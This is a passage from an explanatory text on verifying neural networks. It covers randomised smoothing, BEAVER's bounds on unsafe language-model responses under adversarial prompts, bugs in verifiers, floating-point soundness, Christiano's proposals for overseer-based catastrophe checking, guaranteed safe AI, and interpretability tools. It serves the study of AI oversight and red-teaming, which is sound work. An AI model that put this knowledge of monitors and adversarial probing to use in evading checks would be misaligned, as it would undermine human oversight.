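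The reason is easy to picture when there are only two labels. Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. We know that f gives label A to 90% of the original cloud, but we don't know where the other 10% lies. In the worst case, all of it lies beyond a flat boundary 1.28σ, or 0.64, from x, on the side the cloud moves towards. Label A keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches that boundary. The argument doesn't depend on how f works, so it applies to networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone.

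Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. In the original experiments, it used 100 noisy copies to guess the label A and another 100,000 to count how often f returned A. It used the count to compute a lower limit for pA, took one minus that limit as the upper limit for pB, and put both into the formula. If the lower limit was ½ or less, the program abstained.

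Cohen and colleagues set the confidence level at 99.9%, so for any image there was at most a 0.1% chance that the random copies would lead the program to report a radius within which g was not robust. Over 10,000 images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. Such a program is not a sound verifier in the strict sense, though more copies can make the risk as small as desired. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if f gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the program can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ.

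The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f. A tiny alteration may still change f's answer, so anyone who wants the protection has to use g, which runs f many times for each image. Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per image with a hundred copies of each, but the vote was too close for the program to give an answer on 12% of the images. An attacker can also look for a permitted change that brings the vote close to a tie and makes the program abstain.

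Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, which other certified defences could not handle at the time. They certified 49% of the test images at radius 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At radius 3.0, they certified 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%. Larger radii need more noise, which hides details that the network needs. These radii are also small, since changing each of the 150,528 values in such an image by one level of brightness moves it a distance of 1.5.

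Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that certification requires. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images in the standard way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes training a second network to predict the label probabilities directly. A single calibration step then turns its predictions into radii that hold with high probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) obtains tighter limits from the same samples. Setting a separate limit for pB normally requires dividing the permitted error among all the classes, but the new method typically divides it among the equivalent of three to five.

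The highest recent figures come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which measures distance as the plain sum of the changes. It reports a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3.0. The best earlier results in its comparison are 69.8% and 29.2% at the same radii. Certification is also almost ten times faster, because the method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. The original proof needs no such approximation, so the new figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

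### Bounding the probability of an acceptable response

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce many responses, some acceptable and some not.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and since revised) presents a verifier for measuring how likely a model is to give an acceptable response. The user supplies the model, one prompt and a checker, which is a deterministic program that accepts or rejects a complete response. The verifier returns a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the checker accepts the model's response. The true probability is certain to lie between these bounds, but they are only as meaningful as the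 checker.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token has probability 0.6 and the second has probability 0.5 after the first, the model starts with this pair 30% of the time. BEAVER arranges the possible responses in a tree, where each branch adds one token to a partial response. At any moment, every branch of the tree ends in a response that the checker has accepted, a response that it has rejected, or something unresolved. The probabilities of all these ends add up to 1, so

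lower bound = probability of the accepted responses,
upper bound = 1 − probability of the rejected responses.

Suppose the accepted responses found so far have a total probability of 0.55, the rejected ones 0.25, and the unresolved branches 0.20. The probability of an acceptable response is then between 0.55 and 0.75. If the user requires acceptable responses at least 80% of the time, the model fails, whatever the unresolved branches contain. It may still meet a requirement of 70%. But if one of the unresolved branches is a complete response with probability 0.06 and the checker rejects it, the upper bound falls to 0.69, and the model fails that requirement too.

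BEAVER always continues with the most likely unresolved branch. If that branch ends in a complete response, BEAVER runs the checker on it. If not, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when its budget runs out. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order reaches the tolerance with fewer runs of the model, because every method of this kind has to expand all the partial responses above the tolerance and BEAVER expands only those. BEAVER applies the branch and bound of ordinary verifiers to a model's responses instead of its units. To save memory, it drops very unlikely tokens, and it keeps the upper bound valid by counting their probability as if the checker would accept everything that followed.

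Some checkers can reject a response before it is complete. In a toy example, a model suggests commands for listing the files in a directory, and the checker rejects, among other things, any response that contains a deletion command. BEAVER reaches bounds of 0.58 and 0.91 after eight runs of the model. If it rejects forbidden commands as soon as they appear, it needs only five runs, and the upper bound falls to 0.83.

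### BEAVER's results

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the privacy task, the prompt lists several people's email addresses and then another person's name, and the checker rejects any response containing a real address from a leaked collection. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels as insecure, and the checker looks for known insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence, and the checker is a small classifier that detects abusive language. Each task had 300 prompts, all with added instructions that pushed the model toward these failures.

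The team called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9, and safe otherwise. If the bounds on this probability lay on both sides of 0.9, the prompt stayed open. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
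| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER could verify larger models because it only has to run them, without bounding their internal computations. With 32 prompts running at once, a prompt in the code or toxicity task took about two minutes.

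For comparison, the team built a verifier that samples complete responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified risk in 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts as the sampling verifier did, with less than a quarter of the runs. On code the ratio was only 1.2. On privacy the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs. Sampling does badly on toxicity because a model can be abusive in a huge number of ways, each unlikely, and a sampled response rules out only itself. BEAVER can reject every response that shares an opening as soon as that opening becomes abusive.

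The factor of 7.6 applies only when the bounds have to be certain. Someone who accepts a confidence level, as in randomised smoothing, can get an answer sooner. For example, if five sampled responses to a prompt are all toxic, we can be 99.9% confident that the model's rate of toxic responses to it is above 25%, well over the 10% that makes a prompt risky. That takes at most 160 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged 595 per toxicity prompt on Gemma-3-12B. Certain bounds are more useful when the result is close to the threshold or when others need to reproduce it exactly.

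The main limitation is response length, which was capped at 16 or 32 tokens in these tests because the number of branches grows quickly with each further token. Even at these lengths, between 120 and 161 of the 300 code prompts remained unresolved. Lowering the tolerance by a factor of ten resolved some of them but took five to seven times as many runs. BEAVER also needs the model's exact token probabilities, so outsiders can use it only on models with public weights.

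Wadhwa and colleagues also applied BEAVER to two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Many people judge such a model by reading the chain. The team sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and bounded the probability of an acceptable answer after each chain. On the code task, some chains contained draft code that the checker accepted, but the answer was still risky after 22% of these chains in one model and 49% in the other. In the cases the team examined, the draft stopped before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer.

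### Bounds from one side

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree but look only for harmful responses. Their method first compares the model's average activations on examples of harmful and harmless responses. It then gives priority to branches that are likely and whose activations resemble those of the harmful examples. The method adds up the probabilities of only those responses that the checker has classified as harmful, so the total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm even if the activations are a misleading guide.

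In one experiment, researchers asked a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the ingredients of an explosive, and allowed ordinary sampling and the tree search about 1,000 tokens each. Sampling found no harmful response, which put the probability of one at no more than 5.2%, with 95% confidence. The tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The true value could lie anywhere in this wide range. The search found harmful responses that developers can use to improve the model, but it could not show that such responses were rare.

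BEAVER computes both upper and lower bounds, so it can certify a prompt as safe as well as risky. Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' one-sided method on 50 prompts per task, with a similar budget and two models. On toxicity, it certified 6 prompts as risky for one model and 20 for the other, compared with 8 and 47 for BEAVER. On code, it certified 12 and 13, compared with 19 and 18. The test counted a prompt as risky only if it produced bad responses more than 10% of the time, which was not the problem Nazeri and colleagues had designed their method for.

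Proving that something can happen is generally easier than proving that it is rare. A few responses are enough to establish a lower bound on the probability of harm, but to establish a low upper bound, the verifier must account for almost everything the model might write. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found the same difference when bounding the probability that a model reproduces a given text almost word for word. Its search gives a sound lower bound, but the upper bound is almost always very loose.

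### One prompt, many prompts, all prompts

BEAVER's bounds for a single prompt hold with certainty, but they don't cover rewordings of the same request. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore defined a distribution of prompts for each task by combining 32 to 50 basic requests with 100 to 200 sets of adversarial instructions. The 300 prompts in the tests were a random sample from this distribution. The number of risky prompts in the sample gives a lower limit for the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of the prompts in the toxicity distribution are risky for Gemma-3-12B.

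For privacy, the limit is at least 42% for every model. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but the lowest limits are 27% for code and 14% for toxicity. Since open prompts count as not risky, the true shares may be higher. These distributions are small enough that sampling was not strictly necessary. The code distribution contains 4,096 prompts, and at the team's average of 4.7 seconds per prompt, BEAVER could have processed all of them in less than six hours.

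BEAVER can't practically guarantee a property for all prompts, because it has to run separately on each one, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁰³ prompts of just 20 tokens. An image verifier can cover that many inputs because it bounds the network's output over a whole region of them at once. BEAVER's statistical guarantee covers only prompts drawn from the chosen distribution, and an attacker can write a prompt outside it.

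## What a "proven" answer leaves open

A user can still be wrong about a network after a verifier returns "proven". The verifier may have a bug. The network's outputs on a real computer may differ slightly from its outputs in exact arithmetic. Or the specification may not express what the user wanted.

### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers usually produce no evidence for a "proven" answer. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, consider this a problem because verifiers contain more than 20,000 lines of code, and programs of that size inevitably have bugs.

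Such a bug can go unnoticed for a long time. In the 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported every property in the vision transformer benchmark as proven. No other tool found a counterexample to any of them, but Marabou's answers later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers for errors of this kind. They trained small networks to misclassify a secret input but classify other inputs near it correctly, so that an ordinary search would miss the mistake. A verifier that reports such a network as robust around that input must have a bug.

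The team trained 26 networks, each on 20 random inputs with one of two labels. For ten of the 20, they chose a secret counterexample x* near a corner of the permitted range, where every value changes by at least 98% of the maximum. If y is the correct label and w the wrong one, the part of the loss that creates the mistake is the average over these inputs of

max(0, s_y(x*) − s_w(x*) + 0.01).

This part of the loss falls to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01. The team didn't want a larger lead because it would have made the counterexample easier to find. The rest of the loss came from adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network and trains it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. In two networks the team examined, changing a counterexample by less than 0.001 was enough on average to make the label correct again, although the permitted changes were 0.5 and 0.2.

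Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived a much stronger attack that took 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. The team kept these and mixed them with ordinary queries so that developers could not assume every property was false.

No verifier gave a false proof for the plain ReLU networks. But on two networks with average pooling layers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" properties that had known counterexamples. With one way of splitting cases, they did so for all ten. An average pooling layer slides a window over the image and replaces each patch with its average. Both tools computed their bounds with the same software library, which calculated as if the window always moved by its own width. In these networks it moved by a different amount, so the library returned wrong bounds, and it gave no warning.

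The library's developers fixed the bug once they had the test cases. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have exposed it, since both made the same mistake. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 19 of 20 false properties of vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with a commercial solver but have not found the cause. PyRAT made no errors, though it couldn't run the transformers.

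The competition now includes queries of this kind. All the queries in its version of SoundnessBench had counterexamples in 2025, but only some did in 2026, which makes the right answer harder to guess.

### Errors in the competition

The competition's organisers count wrong answers together with refutations that lack a valid counterexample. For 2025, Kaulen and colleagues give two sets of counts. Under zero tolerance, an input counted as a counterexample only if it violated the property when the organisers ran the network on it. Under the other rule, it also counted if it came within one millionth of violating the property. The table shows both sets and the 2026 counts from Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool did not take part.

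| Tool | 2025, zero tolerance | 2025, tolerance of one millionth | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |

SobolBox had by far the most errors in 2025, although its developer describes its "proven" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It samples inputs spread evenly over the permitted range, searches further around those with the most extreme outputs, and answers "proven" if the outputs it has found stay within the limits. A revised version made only two errors in 2026, but the number of "proven" answers that counted as correct also fell, from 1,122 to 204.

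The tolerance raised the error total for 2025 from 62 to 495. Each tool's increase equals the number of accepted proofs it lost, so all the additional errors were "proven" answers. Some of these answers may have been right, because a property can be true even if some input comes within a millionth of violating it. Under the organisers' 2026 compromise, a tool earns full points for a counterexample whose output comes within one ten-thousandth of violating the property, but the organisers no longer use that counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

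Agate had 955 errors in 2026, which its author attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Faulty counterexamples are easy to catch, but a false proof is counted only if somebody refutes it. α,β-CROWN's single counted error is encouraging but does not rule out others.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can instead write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that proving the whole verifier correct is usually infeasible, but with written proofs only the checker has to be correct, and developers can write the checker in a language suited to formal proof.

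In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended the verifier Marabou to produce proofs that no counterexample exists. Each proof is a tree that branches wherever the verifier split the problem into cases, and each leaf contains a short proof that its case has no counterexample.

The four-unit network from the earlier sections gives an idea of what a leaf contains. Take the property "the output never exceeds 1.5" and the case where x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 are both at least 0. A counterexample in this case would have to satisfy

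- y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄
- h₁ = x₁ − x₂
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 1
- h₄ = 0
- x₁ ≤ 1
- y > 1.5

Adding the five equations gives y = 2x₁ − 1. Adding twice the condition x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.5. The leaf only has to contain the multipliers, which are 1 for each equation and 2 for the condition on x₁. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions like this has no solution.

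The checker multiplies and adds at each leaf, and confirms that every fork covers both states of a unit. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers. When the verifier tightens a bound by some other rule, it records this as a lemma, and the checker confirms that the rule is on an agreed list.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou proved 113 of the properties, and the checker accepted 97 of the proofs in full. The other 16 failed at only 77 leaves, out of more than 1.46 million in all. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then settled each of the 77 in under 20 seconds and confirmed Marabou's conclusion in every case.

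Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than finding them. But Isac and colleagues had switched off several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because they could not yet record proofs for them. The proofs also did not cover the step that simplifies a query before the search. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that verifiers that write proofs generally have to do without some of their optimisations, which slows them down.

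The proofs also take up a lot of memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary steps, which cuts proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. Some true properties may have no short proof. A false property always has a short counterexample, so if every true property had a short proof, NP would equal coNP. Whether it does is an open question in complexity theory, and most researchers expect that it doesn't.

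The checker could have bugs too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a new checker for Marabou's proofs, written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves that the checker works correctly. Most people who use a leading verifier currently have to trust its code, though the competition's organisers would like to require proofs from every tool eventually.

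### The network on a real computer

Even a fully checked proof usually concerns a network that computes in exact arithmetic. Real computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. Double precision, a common format, keeps 53 binary digits, so it can't represent odd numbers above 2⁵³, and adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again. Computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

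A unit in a neural network adds up many products, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. When a graphics processor does many additions in parallel, the order can change from one run to the next. There are more than 34 million ways to group ten numbers when adding them.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that existing verifiers are therefore sound only for the ideal network. Suppose a verifier computes interval bounds for the sum above and subtracts first. Its lower and upper bounds are both 1, which is correct in exact arithmetic. A device that adds the 1 first outputs 0, outside these bounds. Interval bounds would cover the device's result if the verifier had the orders of addition that give the lowest and highest values, but this information is rarely available.

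Even a verifier that runs in exact arithmetic can be wrong about a deployed network, because the network still rounds its calculations. Szász and colleagues found that every verifier they tested could be made to give wrong answers about how a network behaves on real hardware.

This is less of a worry for an engineer checking a network trained in-house than for a customer checking one from an untrusted supplier. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false guarantees in three ordinarily trained image classifiers and found them only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. At the standard sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, the search found no certified test image that a permitted change could turn into another ordinary image that the network misclassifies, because the rounding errors in these networks were too small. But somebody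 who controls the weights can make these errors much larger, which produces false guarantees for ordinary test images.

Murray's remedy extends a simple kind of certificate. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If L is such a constant for the margin between the network's chosen label and another label, then moving the input by a distance of at most ε lowers that margin by at most Lε. In exact arithmetic, the network keeps its label if every margin satisfies

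margin > Lε.

A network in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump even when two inputs are extremely close. Murray keeps the constant of the ideal network and separately works out how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within ε. Put roughly, the condition becomes

margin > Lε + δ,

where δ allows for the rounding errors. With a margin of 0.9, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the ideal network passes because 0.9 is greater than 0.6. The real one also passes if δ is 0.001, but not if it is 0.4.

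The check takes milliseconds per input, and Murray applied it to entire test sets, including one with 500,000 examples. Fewer inputs pass because of the extra condition, but the loss was small except on CIFAR-10, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of it. The theory covers networks with ReLUs and a few other simple activation functions. A proof assistant has checked it, but nobody has proved correct the Python program that issues the certificates, so that program may still have bugs.

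Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option. It stores every number as a whole multiple of one small step, so a computer can add the numbers as integers. As long as none of them becomes too large for the format, the order of addition makes no difference, and the remaining rounding errors have a known limit. Converting the network to this format changes its weights slightly, so the verifier has to prove the property for the converted network. A proof about the original would again concern a different network from the one in use.

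### A box is not a set of sentences

The remaining problem is that a specification may be easy to state formally but not be what anyone cares about. The competition's safeNLP benchmark illustrates this. One of its two networks is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and the benchmark's proposers want to guarantee that a chatbot recognises the question however the user phrases it. The other network concerns medical questions.

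Nobody has a formal definition of "every way of asking whether you are a robot", so the proposers used examples. For each original sentence, they generated variants with altered letters, altered words or new phrasing. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turned each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together. In this benchmark, each embedding has 30 numbers. The proposers then took the smallest box containing the embeddings of all the variants, so each of the 30 numbers can range from its lowest to its highest value among them. The specification requires the network to label every point in the box "positive".

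The verifier analyses a tiny network, with 128 hidden units, that receives only embeddings. A "proven" answer covers infinitely many points, but we can't easily tell which sentences they represent. If two variants had the two-number embeddings (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9), the box would also contain (0.1, 0.9), which is far from both. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and most may not correspond to any sentence.

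A counterexample may be a point in the box of embeddings that no sentence produces, in which case the failure is harmless. A rewording that the proposers did not think of may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The box may also contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning, and the proof then guarantees the wrong label for that sentence. A better verifier would not fix any of these problems, because they come from the embeddings and the choice of box.

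Another benchmark tries to describe the inputs more realistically. It tests whether a classifier of handwritten digits still labels them correctly when they are slanted. Small changes to individual pixels describe a slant poorly, so the benchmark joins the classifier to a second network trained to produce slanted images. The property is that the classifier correctly labels every image the second network produces when that network's controls stay within certain limits. This is closer to what a user would want to know, but the guarantee covers only slants that the second network can produce, so the user has to trust that these include the ones that matter.

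### Christiano's argument

In a February 2018 blog post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, looked for ways to ensure that a powerful AI system would never fail catastrophically, even on inputs unlike its training data. A certificate that no input leads to a catastrophe would be ideal, but large networks are too complex for verifiers, and nobody can write down what counts as a catastrophe.

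Christiano considered the first obstacle serious but not hopeless. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, as certified training now does, and they may only need an easy property that the network satisfies by a wide margin. The lack of a specification looked to him more like an unfixable problem. He described three possible ways around it but found none satisfactory on its own.

The first uses a model of an overseer as the specification, where an overseer is a person or system that can look at an input and the AI's output and recognise when something is badly wrong. People can't write a human overseer as a formula, but they could train a model to predict the overseer's judgements and then prove that the AI never does anything this model would classify as catastrophic. The guarantee then depends on whether the overseer model is reliable. However, the overseer model doesn't have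 to run when people use the AI, so it can be much slower than the AI, and verification could turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one.

Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to bound the probability of toxic responses. They relied on a trained classifier to judge which responses were toxic, so any mistakes the classifier makes carry over into the bounds.

The next idea relies on amplification, Christiano's proposal for building a stronger overseer out of a weaker one. For example, a person could break a hard question into easier ones and give these to many copies of an AI assistant. If we had a trusted model of the weaker overseer, we could combine copies of it into a trusted but slow model of the stronger one. Verification could then help produce a faster model that we also trust, and the process could repeat. The process still needs a trusted model to start from. Christiano suggested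 that getting one might be feasible for a small range of questions or for weak models, or that one could start from a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules instead of a person.

His third idea is to use verification methods without a formal specification. Suppose an adversary is looking for an input that makes the system fail. Checking every input would prove that the adversary cannot succeed, but there are far too many. A verifier shortens the proof by giving the adversary more freedom than it really has. Linear relaxation, for example, also allows combinations of activations that no real input produces. If the adversary can't make the system fail even with this extra freedom, no real input can.

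Christiano proposed something similar with a catastrophe checker, such as an overseer who judges individual cases. Researchers would extend the checker to judge these unreal attacks too, then train an adversary to look for one that the checker calls catastrophic. If the adversary failed, its failure would be stronger evidence than an ordinary failed attack, because its task was easier. It would not be proof, since another adversary might succeed. The proposal also leaves open how a person could judge a "catastrophe" in a situation that can't occur.

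The main objection in the comments concerned how much work the overseer would have to do. Verifiers are usually designed on the assumption that the specification can be checked quickly and as often as needed, but an overseer's judgements take time and effort. One commenter expected a worst-case guarantee to take many times more queries than training the system, and the ratio to get worse in more complex environments. The verifier would also somehow have to extend the overseer's judgements from a limited number of cases to every possible input.

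One reply was that running the specification would take only somewhat more compute than running the AI, so it should increase the compute needed for verification only somewhat. Another was that the number of queries depends on what one wants to prove. If the property is easy to satisfy and the behaviour the system has to learn is hard, verification may add little to the compute needed for training. The commenter accepted that the objection does not hold in every case and so is not a clear obstruction. How easy it is to avoid catastrophes remained an open question, and the answer probably varies by task.

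### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Many of the outcomes people worry about happen in the world rather than in a network's outputs. A sequence of commands may be harmless in one factory and cause an explosion in another. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a three-part approach that takes this into account. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

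A world model is attractive because it lets the specification refer to things people care about, such as temperatures or collisions, instead of pixels or embeddings. The model can allow for uncertainty by including a range of possible outcomes, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also allowed for weaker and stronger versions of each part.

Andrew Dickson published a critique the same year, arguing mainly that a proof concerns symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model that connects the two. Engineers have good models of some machines. But proving that an AI system will not help create a dangerous pathogen, for example, would require a model of how unfamiliar molecules affect the human body, and nobody has one rigorous enough for a proof. Even a perfect model would need more detailed measurements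 of the current state of the world than anyone can make. Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

Both sides can agree that the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, but they disagree about whether adequate models are possible for the dangers that matter most. Approximate models are often good enough in engineering, where designers can add a safety margin. A safety margin is much harder to define for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because there is no accepted model of how they will respond.

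A few benchmarks in the 2026 competition give some idea of what works today, because they combine a network with a model of its surroundings. One of them, cersyve, contains common control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the system's state. A network marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove that every state marked safe satisfies the safety constraints and that the system always moves from such a state to another state marked safe. Together, these properties mean the system stays safe indefinitely if the model of its motion is right. The guarantee covers a whole region of states, but the networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

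Another benchmark concerns the stability of a drone that moves in two dimensions. It replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so that the verifier only has to deal with ReLUs. A "proven" answer is therefore about an approximation of a simplified drone. This is a reasonable use of verification, because an engineer could measure the approximation error and allow for it, but that work lies outside the proof, even though the drone's physics is well understood.

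AI has made proofs much easier to write. Murray developed the formal proofs behind the floating-point certificates with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally checked the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. This weakens any objection to guaranteed safe AI based on the labour of writing proofs, but it does little to answer Dickson, whose objection was about modelling and measuring the world. Somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement describes the real system and rules out the outcomes people want to avoid, because a proof checker can't do that.

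## How transparency tools produce something to inspect

A transparency tool needs only the network and usually some inputs to run the network on, not a specification. The hard part for the user is interpreting the picture, list or diagram the tool produces.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image to which a classifier's score is most sensitive. The tool takes a network, one image and one label k, and computes the gradient of the label's score with respect to each input value:

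gᵢ = ∂sₖ/∂xᵢ.

This is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Backpropagation, the procedure that finds gradients during training, computes this rate for every input value in a single backward pass. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, three for each pixel's colour. The tool commonly sets each pixel's brightness to the largest of its three gradients, ignoring their signs. For a photograph that the network labels "tennis ball", the result might be a dark image with a bright patch over the ball, or over the racket next to it.

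Verifiers use the same kind of gradient to change the image automatically when they search for counterexamples, rather than displaying it for a person to inspect.

In the four-unit network from the earlier sections, the output near the point (0.9, 0.4) is 2x₁ − 1. The gradients are therefore 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and a saliency map would show x₁ as bright and x₂ as black. Small changes to x₂ don't affect the output, but lowering x₂ to 0 raises it from 0.8 to 1, so a reader might wrongly conclude from the map that x₂ doesn't matter.

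In a variant called integrated gradients, the user chooses a baseline, such as a black image, and the tool averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image. It then multiplies each input's average gradient by the amount that input changed. The results add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the baseline and the real image, so each input gets a share of that difference. If the baseline is the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), then x₁ gets 0.8 and x₂ gets 0. If it is the corner (0, 0), x₁ gets 0.42 and x₂ gets −0.62. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains a rise in output from 0 to 0.8 and the second a fall from 1 to 0.8, so a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret the map.

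Even a good map shows where the network is sensitive but not what it responds to there. A bright patch over the ball could mean that the network relies on the colour, the round outline or the fuzzy surface. To find out, the reader has to change one of these features and run the network again.

### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation starts from a unit instead of an image and searches for an input that excites it. The tool takes a network and a chosen unit, and looks for the image x that maximises

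h(x) − λR(x),

where h(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural-looking images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The program begins with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises this quantity. What comes out is a synthetic image, perhaps full of fur or curved edges.

The penalty, or regularisation, makes the picture understandable to a person. Without it, the search usually produces fine-grained noise that strongly excites the unit but looks meaningless, similar to the tiny changes that can turn a photograph into an adversarial example. One common choice of R adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images. Many programs also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that still excite the unit after these changes.

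Regularisation also affects what the picture shows. The unit h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is an example, with neighbouring pixels as its two inputs. Without a penalty, the best image is (1, 0), which gives an activation of 1. With the smoothness penalty and λ = 1, the program maximises d − d², where d = x₁ − x₂, which is largest at d = ½. The picture then has half the contrast of the unpenalised one. Several images are equally good, including (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5), so the starting point determines which one the program produces.

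The viewer still has to name the pattern and decide whether it explains the unit's behaviour on ordinary images. The picture shows an extreme case, and the unit may respond weakly to many other things. It may also respond strongly to several unrelated things, but a single run of the search finds only one of them. People therefore often also look at the real images that activate the unit most.

### Sparse autoencoders

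Units that respond to unrelated things are common in language models too, and superposition is probably one reason. A model with more features than units can't represent each feature with its own unit. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to recover the separate features by rewriting the model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary.

To train one, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and record the activations at one place in it. For each list of activations x, the autoencoder computes

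f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The list f contains the strength of every feature, and it is much longer than x. Each column of W_d is the direction in which one feature pushes the activations, and these columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first part is the reconstruction error, which is small when the features reproduce the original activations. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which is small when few features are active. Training also has to keep the columns of W_d at a fixed length, or it could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long.

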